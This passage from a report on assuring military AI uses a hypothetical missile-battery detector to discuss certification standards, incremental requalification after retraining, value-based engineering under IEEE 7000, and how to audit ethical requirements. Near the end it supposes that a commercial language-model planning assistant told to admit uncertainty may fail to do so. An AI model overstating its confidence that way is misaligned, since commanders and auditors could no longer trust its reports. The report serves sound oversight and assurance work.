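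A common standard could save allies a lot of work. Johnson hoped that if two countries had similar processes, one might accept a model the other had certified rather than repeat the whole process. It makes little sense for each of NATO's 32 members to audit the same detector from the beginning. Shared testing has at least started, with NATO's test range in Latvia holding its first TEVV campaign for uncrewed systems in March 2026.

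### The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets legal requirements for civilian AI according to its risk. It doesn't apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by ministries or private contractors. This exclusion exists largely because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states.

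The word "exclusively" matters for companies that sell to both civilian and military customers. Suppose a company sells a system that spots people crossing a border at night to a border agency, and a version of it to an army. The border agency's version falls under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Once those rules apply, the company will have to manage risks, check its data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logs, and make human oversight possible. The Act doesn't require any of this for the army's version. But the company will already have most of the paperwork, so the army can ask for it in the contract at little extra cost.

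The EU AI Act requires makers of general-purpose language models who sell in the EU to prepare technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. A military buyer benefits from both, even though the Act does not cover military use.

If the army retrains the system on classified images or fits a new sensor, however, the civilian file no longer describes what the army is using. The file probably also contains little about how the system behaves when people try to deceive it. The civilian regulator has no power over the military version, so the army has to find someone else to check it.

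### Unsettled measures and secret thresholds

Standards need measures, and some important ones are still vague. The TAID Working Group lists 45 properties for assessing military AI. It defines one of them, robustness, as maintaining the intended level of performance "under any circumstances", which no system can do and no test could confirm.

EASA asks developers for "quantifiable generalization bounds", which are limits on how much worse a model could do on new data than in its tests. It is still running a research project to find practical ways to provide them. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) also reports uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

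A standards committee may publish too late to be useful if it waits for good measures, but publishing sooner may make bad ones standard. The committee could avoid much of this problem by standardising the settled parts first. Developers already know how to record where an image came from or which version of a model passed a test, and those methods will probably still be sound in ten years. The committee could put the measures in separate annexes and revise them more often. The ED-324 committee is doing something similar by leaving reinforcement learning to a separate report, due in mid-2027.

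Armed forces also keep many thresholds secret. An enemy who learned that the detector needs to find launchers only from below 3,000 metres could exploit that limit. A public standard can still specify how testers calculate a detection rate, while a classified contract sets the required rate. But outsiders then learn very little from the fact that a system passed. If one ally requires 80% and another 95%, neither can safely rely on the other's certificate unless they exchange the figures.

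### Approving a model by morning

Frequent retraining is the most serious difficulty for a military process standard. If the enemy camouflages its batteries overnight, the developers can't go through the whole W-shaped cycle again before the next mission. They could instead repeat only the steps that the change affects. EASA's guidance already takes this approach when developers change the hardware or software that runs a model. They can't assume that the earlier approval still holds, so they have to analyse the effects and work out which checks to repeat.

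For the retrained detector, an incremental requalification might look like this:

- The team adds camouflage to the operational design domain and leaves the rest alone.
- Someone checks the new images and their labels. Hashes confirm that the old images haven't changed.
- Testers rerun every test on the development computer, because new weights could affect the answer to any image.
- The drone's hardware and other software are the same, so testers only need to confirm that the new model gives the same outputs there.

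Running the tests again may take only minutes, and the old version makes the results more informative. Suppose the old model found 380 of 400 ordinary batteries and the new one finds 372. If the two figures came from separate sets of images, a drop from 95% to 93% could easily be chance. But both models saw the same images. Say the new one missed 12 batteries that the old one had found, and found 4 that the old one had missed. If retraining had made no difference overall, each of those 16 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of 12 or more going against the new model would be:

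(1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁶ = 2,517 ÷ 65,536 ≈ 3.8%

The five numbers on the left are the numbers of ways in which 12, 13, 14, 15 or 16 of the changes could go against the new model. So by morning the commander would have fairly good evidence that it is slightly worse at finding ordinary batteries. That may be worth accepting if it is much better at finding camouflaged ones.

The approval authority and the developers could agree on most of this in peacetime. They would list the changes that qualify for the short process, the tests that a new model has to pass, and the results that would require a return to the old version. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts plans of this kind for medical AI. An update for a new type of camouflage might qualify. The tests would still contain very few images of that camouflage, so the short process can't remove the uncertainty about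 how well the new model recognizes it.

Checks during operation could do some of the verification. The white paper recommends a managed transition towards more of these checks, and *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) sets out a method for assuring safety continuously throughout a system's life. For example, engineers could put a small program of ordinary code around the detector. It might discard any "launcher" that is 40 metres long, block alarms from outside the approved area, and warn the operator when the images are too dark. The team could develop this program with the V-model, and it would work the same way however often someone retrained the model.

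Such a program can stop some false alarms, but it can do little about missed batteries. Relying on checks in service also means finding some faults only after they have done harm. That is easier to accept for a reconnaissance drone, whose operator can look again, than for a weapon that destroys itself on impact.

### Who writes the standards

The companies that will have to follow these standards write much of them. EUROCAE has nearly 500 members, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its full members nominate the candidates for the council that approves its publications. The chairs of its AI committee work for Airbus and Thales. One of them, Fateh Kaakai of Thales, also co-wrote the European Defence Agency's white paper. Ten of the paper's 16 listed authors work for companies.

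This isn't evidence that anyone weakened the text. Few people outside these companies know how to build such systems, and regulators take part in the committee too. The limit at grade C suggests that caution had some influence. But companies have an interest in requirements they already meet, and large ones can spare more engineers for years of meetings than small ones. The committee describes its contributors as industry, authorities and universities, so people who might be harmed by a detector's mistake have no clear representative.

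The FAA has a different concern, that ED-324 emphasises the development process over the resulting model. With Batch 17, the developers could have documented every step of the labelling and the rule would still have been bad. A team can comply with a process and still produce a bad model, especially if the auditor checks that a document exists without asking whether it makes sense.

The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties of the finished model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. That would catch some bad models produced by a tidy process, but it still depends on testing and so has the same limits. The committee's slides go further, describing safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This may be reasonable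 for an altitude adviser with well-understood errors, but for a targeting system it leaves out whether anyone should attack the objects that the system correctly finds.

A buyer who checks the evidence behind a certificate is less likely to mistake compliance for safety. For the detector, an auditor could ask the team, without warning, to repeat one step of the W-shaped cycle. If the team can't reproduce its own test result, or explain why a doubtful shape counts as a launcher under the labelling guide, the buyer has good reason to distrust the certificate.

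## What does ethical design before coding contribute?

The labelling rule that led the detector to mistake a lorry carrying drainage pipes for a launcher put the safety of aircrews ahead of that of people on the ground, and perhaps no commander ever read it. Supporters of ethical design want people to make such decisions openly in the first stage of software engineering, when they settle what a system is for and what it must do.

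The argument for ethical design before coding is mostly practical. Winkler (2023), in *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering*, concludes that ethical problems enter software mainly at the start of a project, especially when a team writes its requirements. Later changes cost more and meet more resistance. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, report that a telemedicine company had already fixed its business purpose when the ethical analysis began, and its managers were then less willing to change course. Before it signs a contract, an air force can cheaply settle whether the missile-battery detector should send anything to targeting staff or only warn crewed aircraft to stay away.

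Ethical principles alone probably don't have much effect. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024) cites a study of software engineering students and professional developers in which those who had read a code of ethics gave much the same survey answers as those who hadn't.

### From a purpose to a requirement

Value-based engineering is a method for turning values into requirements. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, published it as the standard IEEE 7000 in 2021, and it is now also an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the IEEE standard and Winkler was a member, so they know the method well but aren't neutral.

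A team begins with a concept of operations, a plain description of what the system will do, where, for whom and with what data. It also sets the system's boundary. If the detector's boundary is the drone, the team will mostly discuss cameras and flight safety, but if it includes the staff who choose targets, the team will also discuss the farm workers beside the lorry. The TAID Working Group suggests imagining the system in use worldwide, affecting millions of people, to identify as many consequences as possible.

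Next, the team identifies the stakeholders, meaning anyone who can affect the system or be affected by it. Some can't attend a workshop, so the team may appoint an advocate with the credentials to speak for them.

The stakeholders then look for values by answering three questions, each based on an ethical theory:

- Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences. Which values would the system help or harm if it were in wide use? With the detector, fewer crews would fly within range of missiles, but more mistaken reports might reach the targeting staff.
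- Virtue ethics is about character. What would the system do to the people involved over the years? An operator who clears alarms all day may stop thinking of each one as a decision.
- Duty ethics is about principles that hold whatever the consequences. Which principles do the team members consider too important to lose? One might be that nobody should become a target because a machine couldn't tell what it was looking at.

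A project in a culture with its own ethical tradition can add a fourth question from that tradition.

Ethical design before coding can identify many relevant values. In three case studies, stakeholders named an average of 16 to 19 values each. Students who analysed a telemedicine platform found 54 values it might harm and 63 it might promote.

The Value Lead, who runs the process, is supposed to keep ready-made lists of values away from the stakeholders at this point. Spiekermann and Winkler describe students who studied a system for tracking elderly customers in a fashion shop. One group, which had read a list that included privacy, named privacy as the main ethical issue. Another group, which hadn't seen the list but had visited the shop and talked to customers, chose helpfulness as the most important value. TAID Working Group members add that the roughly 80 published papers with such lists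 leave out values that matter in defence, such as proportionality and self-protection.

The team groups the answers around core values, which people want for their own sake, and "value qualities", the specific ways each core value appears in the system. It then fills gaps using the law and the philosophical literature. Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the groups by seven criteria, including whether the system is good for society, whether it uses people merely as a means, and whether leaders can accept responsibility for the ranking. Existing laws and guidelines also inform the ranking, so the method still uses the lists, but later in the process. In the shop, they would probably raise privacy's rank again.

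The team turns each value quality into one or more ethical value requirements, which a system function or an organisational measure can meet. The shop's tracking app, for example, needs a help button and enough staff to answer the calls. A requirement can include a threshold that testers can check later.

In the last design step, the team assesses risk by identifying what could prevent the system from meeting each requirement (a threat) and what would stop that from happening (a control). If a threat endangers a core value, the team has to carry out a deeper assessment. With a weapon, this would probably be necessary most of the time.

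A Value Register links all of this in a numbered chain from value to control. The team maintains the register after the system enters service, and repeats the analysis if an expected value does not materialise or an unexpected one appears.

### The Value Lead

The Value Lead coordinates this work from within the engineering team. The job requires knowledge of ethics, law and engineering, and the discipline to keep one's own opinions out of the results. Spiekermann and Winkler stress that managers and developers share responsibility for ethics, so the Value Lead is not "the person in charge of ethics". The IEEE accredits Value Leads for a limited period and can withdraw the accreditation for misconduct. According to the TAID Working Group, candidates must also demonstrate integrity and moral behaviour, which seems hard for an examiner to check.

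Winkler considers the role "too powerful and therefore dangerous". The same person helps to identify and rank the values, negotiates compromises and writes the record. Winkler was also unsure where people with all these skills would come from. The standard doesn't require a team to involve an ethicist.

A project could reduce the problem by dividing the work. The standard already describes other roles, including a moderator, a risk lead and a transparency manager. For an audit, the most important precaution is to have someone other than the register's author judge it.

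### GhostPlay and the imaginary tank

The main published attempt to apply the method to military AI comes from Germany. Hofstetter and Verbovszky described it in *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"* (2023), which they wrote as part of GhostPlay, a publicly funded project to develop AI for fast military decisions. Innere Führung is the moral code of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. Under this code, soldiers are "citizens in uniform" who must refuse orders that violate the constitution and who have some freedom in how they carry out a mission.

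The study draws on 2022 interviews with ten officers and does not claim that they were representative. All ten supported military use of AI, and they agreed that the military leader who uses a system is responsible for what it does. In return, officers wanted realistic training, quality assurance and the freedom to decide for themselves whether to use it. One officer thought that even if an AI's decision led to fewer deaths, it might be worse for the relatives of those who died, because they would have nobody to talk to about it.

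The study then considers an imaginary "Smart Gepard", an uncrewed version of the real Gepard, which is an anti-aircraft tank with a crew of three. The core value is human dignity, and one of its value qualities is that a person authorises fire. Three example requirements are that the tank displays the probability that the target is a legitimate adversary (98.9% in the example), shows a countdown of how long firing would still be useful, and provides a button with which a person hands over the engagement. Hofstetter and Verbovszky also suggest controls, such as checking the countdown on data unlike those the developers used, or publishing the test data.

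These are illustrations. The study doesn't report any requirements that GhostPlay adopted or any tests of a system built to meet them, and there don't seem to be any later published results. So the study shows how someone might apply the method to a weapon, but not whether doing so would make the weapon better.

The examples also show how easily a requirement can fail to protect the value it was written for. Developers can test whether the countdown is accurate, but an accurate countdown may hurry the operator into pressing the button, which is unlikely to be what the officers meant by human authorisation. The 98.9% figure could mislead the operator, because a model's confidence can be badly wrong, as the US Air Force's testers found, and because whether a target is "legitimate" depends on facts that its appearance may not reveal. None of the three features gives a commander the right to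 refuse to use the tank, although the officers had asked for that choice.

Hofstetter has several interests in the method. When the study appeared, she was GhostPlay's Value Lead and a founder and co-managing director of 21strategies, which is named on the interview records. She also represented Germany on NATO's AI review board. She later co-wrote the TAID Working Group's white paper for the European Defence Agency, which recommends value-based engineering and a certified Value Lead for every system. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few people know both this method and defence AI, and it doesn't make the recommendation wrong. But it makes independent evidence more important, and the white paper's ethics chapter offers none from a military system.

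### From protecting civilians to a log entry

The missile-battery detector is a better test of the method because its faults are already known. Suppose the team ranks the protection of civilians highest. One value quality of that protection is restraint in cases of doubt.

"The detector must not endanger civilians" would be useless as a requirement, because nobody could test it. A better version is that the detector abstains when it can't tell a launcher from a civilian vehicle. To abstain, it reports "unsure" and asks for another look, and nothing goes to the targeting staff in the meantime. The team adds two thresholds:

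- The detector marks fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as launchers.
- It abstains on no more than 1% of all objects.

The second requirement rules out a detector that satisfies the first by always abstaining. Even at 1%, a search of 100,000 objects could leave up to 1,000 images to check, which would take nearly three hours at ten seconds each. The air force therefore also needs an organisational requirement to provide the staff.

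A programmer could implement the rule with a few lines of ordinary code around the model. A score of 0.90 or more would produce "launcher", a score from 0.30 up to 0.90 would produce "unsure", and anything lower would produce no report.

This code wouldn't have saved the lorry, which scored 0.94. The model was confident but wrong, and the risk step should identify that as a threat. Comparing several copies of the model would hardly have helped either, because all five that investigators retrained with batch 17 gave the lorry similarly high scores. The control has to start earlier, with the labels. If two labellers disagree about an image, the developers must either leave it out of training or use it as an example of an unclear object.

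The contractor's guide said the opposite. With this control in the register, anyone who compared the two documents could have spotted the conflict before the developers trained the model.

For the test, the air force collects 10,000 images of different civilian vehicles that the supplier has never seen, including lorries with long loads under tarpaulins. The detector passes if it marks four or fewer of them as launchers. If it wrongly marked 1 in 1,000 such vehicles on average, it would be expected to mark ten in the test and would have about a 3% chance of passing. A separate test on an ordinary mix of objects checks whether the detector stays within its limit on abstentions.

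The register and the log might then contain these entries:

| Number | Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Core value | Protection of civilians |
| 1.2 | Value quality | Restraint in cases of doubt |
| 1.2.1 | Ethical value requirement | Abstain when a launcher and a civilian vehicle can't be told apart, within the two thresholds |
| 1.2.1-T1 | Threat | Doubtful training images with confident labels |
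| 1.2.1-C1 | Control | No "launcher" label if labellers disagree |
| 1.2.1-V1 | Test | Model 3.3 marked 3 of 10,000 civilian vehicles: pass |
| Log | Event in service | Flight 240, model 3.3, score 0.52, "unsure" under 1.2.1; second pass showed a lorry; no report sent |

### What the chain gives an auditor

An auditor can follow the chain in both directions. They can start from a value and check whether it led to a requirement, a test and a log entry. A value that led to none of these is a visible gap, like those GAO found in four American projects. The auditor can also start from a log entry and trace it back to the reason for the rule and the people who approved it.

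The auditor can also compare the detector's behaviour in service with the thresholds. If the detector abstains on 6% of objects in March, the landscape may have changed or the enemy may be using new camouflage. If it never abstains, someone may have switched the rule off. If operators forward "unsure" images without a second look, the organisation is failing to meet its requirement even though the software is meeting its own.

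However, a register is easy to write afterwards. One written the week before the audit could look very similar to one that guided the design, so the auditor would want dated versions with hashes from before coding began.

A certificate of compliance is weaker evidence. According to the TAID Working Group, a system can comply fully, by following the process and providing the forms, or partially, by demonstrating either the process or its results. Those results are documents such as lists of values, requirements and a risk assessment, and as described, they don't include a test of the finished system.

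### Australian questions and a medical drone

Australia's approach came out of a 2019 workshop in Canberra with 104 people from 45 organisations. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) sorts the workshop's results into five "facets", each with questions to ask: responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. Participants had noticed that existing principles could contradict each other, so the report doesn't add another set. It isn't an official position of the Australian defence department.

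The method has three tools. A checklist covers matters such as the military context and the decisions the AI will support. A risk matrix gives each issue an action, a deadline and a responsible person. For projects with higher ethical risk, the contractor must also write a legal and ethical assurance plan, which can feed into the legal review of a weapon. The method is more practical than value-based engineering in one respect, because a contract can require the plan by a certain date. But Blanchard and colleagues object that the method doesn't show how to get from the facets to ethical requirements. Value-based engineering devotes most of its effort to that step, so the two could work well together.

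ATRACT is a British research project to build a drone that helps medics decide which battlefield casualties to treat first. *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, by Lee, Kenning and colleagues, expands the UK Ministry of Defence's five principles to eight headings and provides a one-page summary with boxes for yes, no, partial and not applicable. A tick beside "Justice" gives very little information, so developers also have to complete a detailed version.

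Some of the checklist's items are specific enough to audit. Medics must be able to override the system, the team must record false positives and false negatives, and users must be able to trace which data and model produced a recommendation. Others, such as operating "fairly", have no threshold. The checklist also covers whether a medical drone that observes its surroundings could become a source of intelligence and so breach the Geneva Conventions. That question belongs at the very start of a project, and test results for the triage software wouldn't answer it.

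### Writing the law into the software

"Lawful by design" proposals go further by building legal rules into the system. Devitt and colleagues think this may be possible where a rule is clear enough for a computer to interpret, but they note that many laws aren't that clear even to people and have complicated conditions and links to other laws.

MinAI is a proposed, modest form of ethical AI that only blocks plainly forbidden actions. A weapon might recognise a red cross and divert the strike, or a surface-to-air missile might abort an attack on an airliner. The alternative, MaxAI, would also have to determine which actions are acceptable. MinAI seems much more achievable, and mistaken attacks on hospitals show why it could save lives.

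MinAI would also give an auditor a narrow rule to test. But an enemy who knew the rule could paint red crosses on launchers, and designers would have to expect this illegal deception, known as perfidy. MinAI also does not protect people without a protective symbol, such as farm workers unloading pipes.

### How much evidence is there?

The evidence for value-based engineering is thin. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) mentions four case studies, all by the method's developers. In one civilian trial, the technology chief of UNICEF's Yoma platform said the method would change 80–85% of how one designs a system, and that they would "definitely use it again". Spiekermann and Winkler also report that the method detects ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. That is encouraging, but finding more potential harms doesn't necessarily make a product safer.

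A proper comparison would require two teams to build the same software, one with the method and one without. Winkler writes that nobody has done this for any method of its kind, because it would be expensive and hard to control.

Winkler ran an experiment that compared requirements instead of finished products. Each of the 293 participants, mostly students, read a short description of goals, needs, ordinary user requirements or one of two concepts of values, then wrote down what a navigation app should never lack. Another 162 people rated the resulting requirements for their effects on individuals, society, the economy, the environment and the app's long-term use. The ratings barely differed between the descriptions, and Winkler calls the results inconclusive.

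This is weak evidence against the full method, since participants spent about five minutes on the task and nobody asked them the three ethical questions. But it suggests that a team gains little by simply calling its goals "values".

Despite the lack of evidence, the method is worth trying on some projects, because most of its steps are ordinary requirements work with ethical questions added, and a few months of it costs little compared with a weapon. Those reasons don't justify the white paper's recommendation to use it on every project. An air force could learn a lot by giving two teams the same concept of operations for a detector, letting only one use the method, and later checking which set of requirements anticipated more of the faults that testers found.

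### When values conflict

The standard draws on the philosopher Max Scheler, who held that values exist independently of what anyone thinks of them. The method therefore ranks core values but doesn't trade them off against each other. Scheler's theory also offers a reply to a view that one German general described in the interviews, when he said some people would define ethics as "when we win and they lose". Many philosophers would reject the theory, though, and an engineer could reasonably ask why a drone project should depend on it.

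A ranking of values is hard to apply because it doesn't specify how much of one value to give up for another. Blanchard and colleagues compare ethical principles to constitutional ones, which are broad enough to conflict in particular cases and can't settle those conflicts by themselves. For the detector, ranking civilians above aircrews doesn't determine how many missed batteries are acceptable to avoid one false report.

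Somebody decides this anyway when choosing the threshold. Leave aside the "unsure" option, and let p be the probability that an object is a launcher, F the harm of a false report and M the harm of a missed launcher. Reporting the object does less expected harm than ignoring it if

(1 − p) × F < p × M

This is true when p exceeds F/(F + M). The original threshold was 0.90. If the scores are accurate probabilities, that threshold implies that a false report is nine times as bad as a missed battery. But the labelling guide was based on the assumption that a miss was worse, which would put the threshold below 0.50. The air force had built two opposite value judgements into one detector, presumably without noticing.

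This is also the best defence of the method against the objection that people disagree about values. They can keep disagreeing about Scheler's theory of values as long as someone has to write down one ratio, give reasons for it and sign it. The law rules out some ratios, and critics of a lawful one have a specific figure to dispute.

Other conflicts are harder to reduce to a ratio. Sending a full log from the drone helps traceability but may reveal its position. Blanchard and colleagues point out that choosing between checks also involves values. Publishing assessments after deployment mainly serves transparency and public trust, while audits beforehand do more to keep a system in line with its principles. They criticise American defence guidance for leaving such judgements to practitioners who may lack the expertise. A Value Lead might help with that, but someone with the authority to answer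 for the decision should still make it.

### Who speaks for people under attack?

People who live near the launchers have the most to lose from the detector's errors, and no air force will invite them to a design workshop. Hofstetter and Verbovszky acknowledge that a Smart Gepard in combat would affect civilians and opposing governments, but all ten of their interviewees were Bundeswehr officers.

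Blanchard and colleagues distinguish consulting stakeholders from letting them help reach the conclusions. Participation has more democratic weight, but participants need enough information to discuss the system properly, and defence secrecy limits what they can be told. Winkler finds that the standard offers no meaningful way to limit how many stakeholders a team should consider, and a weapon might affect everyone within its range.

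Advocates are the most realistic way to represent civilians in the design. A humanitarian lawyer or someone who has investigated civilian deaths could have told the team that farmers carry long loads under tarpaulins, without seeing any classified images. Most of what an advocate needs to know is in the concept of operations, and the team could write an unclassified version of it.

A project can appoint and pay an advocate and still ignore them. It would help if advocates could enter their objections in the register under their own names and the team had to answer each in writing. An auditor could then see what the team knew about the danger to civilians when it chose its thresholds.

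### Measuring ethics

Hofstetter and Verbovszky claim too much when they write that well-formulated requirements make the ethics of an AI "measurable". The test measures how often the detector mistakes civilian vehicles for launchers, which is only one part of protecting civilians. The white paper that recommends the method also acknowledges a "dearth" of suitable indicators for ethical practice and design.

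Poor measures can also do harm. Blanchard and colleagues warn that relying only on numbers is likely to produce superficial compliance. A supplier could meet the 1-in-1,000 limit by training heavily on ordinary cars, which are easy, and neglecting the loaded lorries that caused the problem.

An auditor can check a particular ethical promise without a single score for ethics, just as safety engineers test brakes and fire doors separately without a universal unit of safety. The detector's team can set a separate limit for loaded lorries, have people review a sample of the "unsure" cases, and record what the numbers don't measure. An auditor could then say that the system met these requirements, which is a narrower claim than calling it ethical, but one that others can check.

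### When the model doesn't follow the requirement

Even if the team writes "abstain when uncertain" in the register, the trained model may still give a load of pipes a confidence score of 0.94.

It helps to implement as much of the requirement as possible outside the model, in ordinary code that can apply the thresholds, stop an "unsure" image from reaching the targeting staff, and write the log entry every time. The rest depends on the labels, the training and the tests, all of which have limits. The requirement is still useful when the model breaks it, because it defines what counts as a failure and developers can use it to identify which test to repeat.

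Ethical design is harder with commercial language models because the buyer doesn't control the training. A headquarters can instruct a planning assistant to admit when it is unsure, but the assistant may not do so. Spiekermann and Winkler write that the standard requires partners who will give access to their systems, which many suppliers won't do. They add that an organisation may have to drop a preferred supplier or build a component itself. Few armed forces could build their own frontier model, but those that buy one can still decide beforehand what the assistant may be used for, and keep it out of any task where it fails the test for abstaining.
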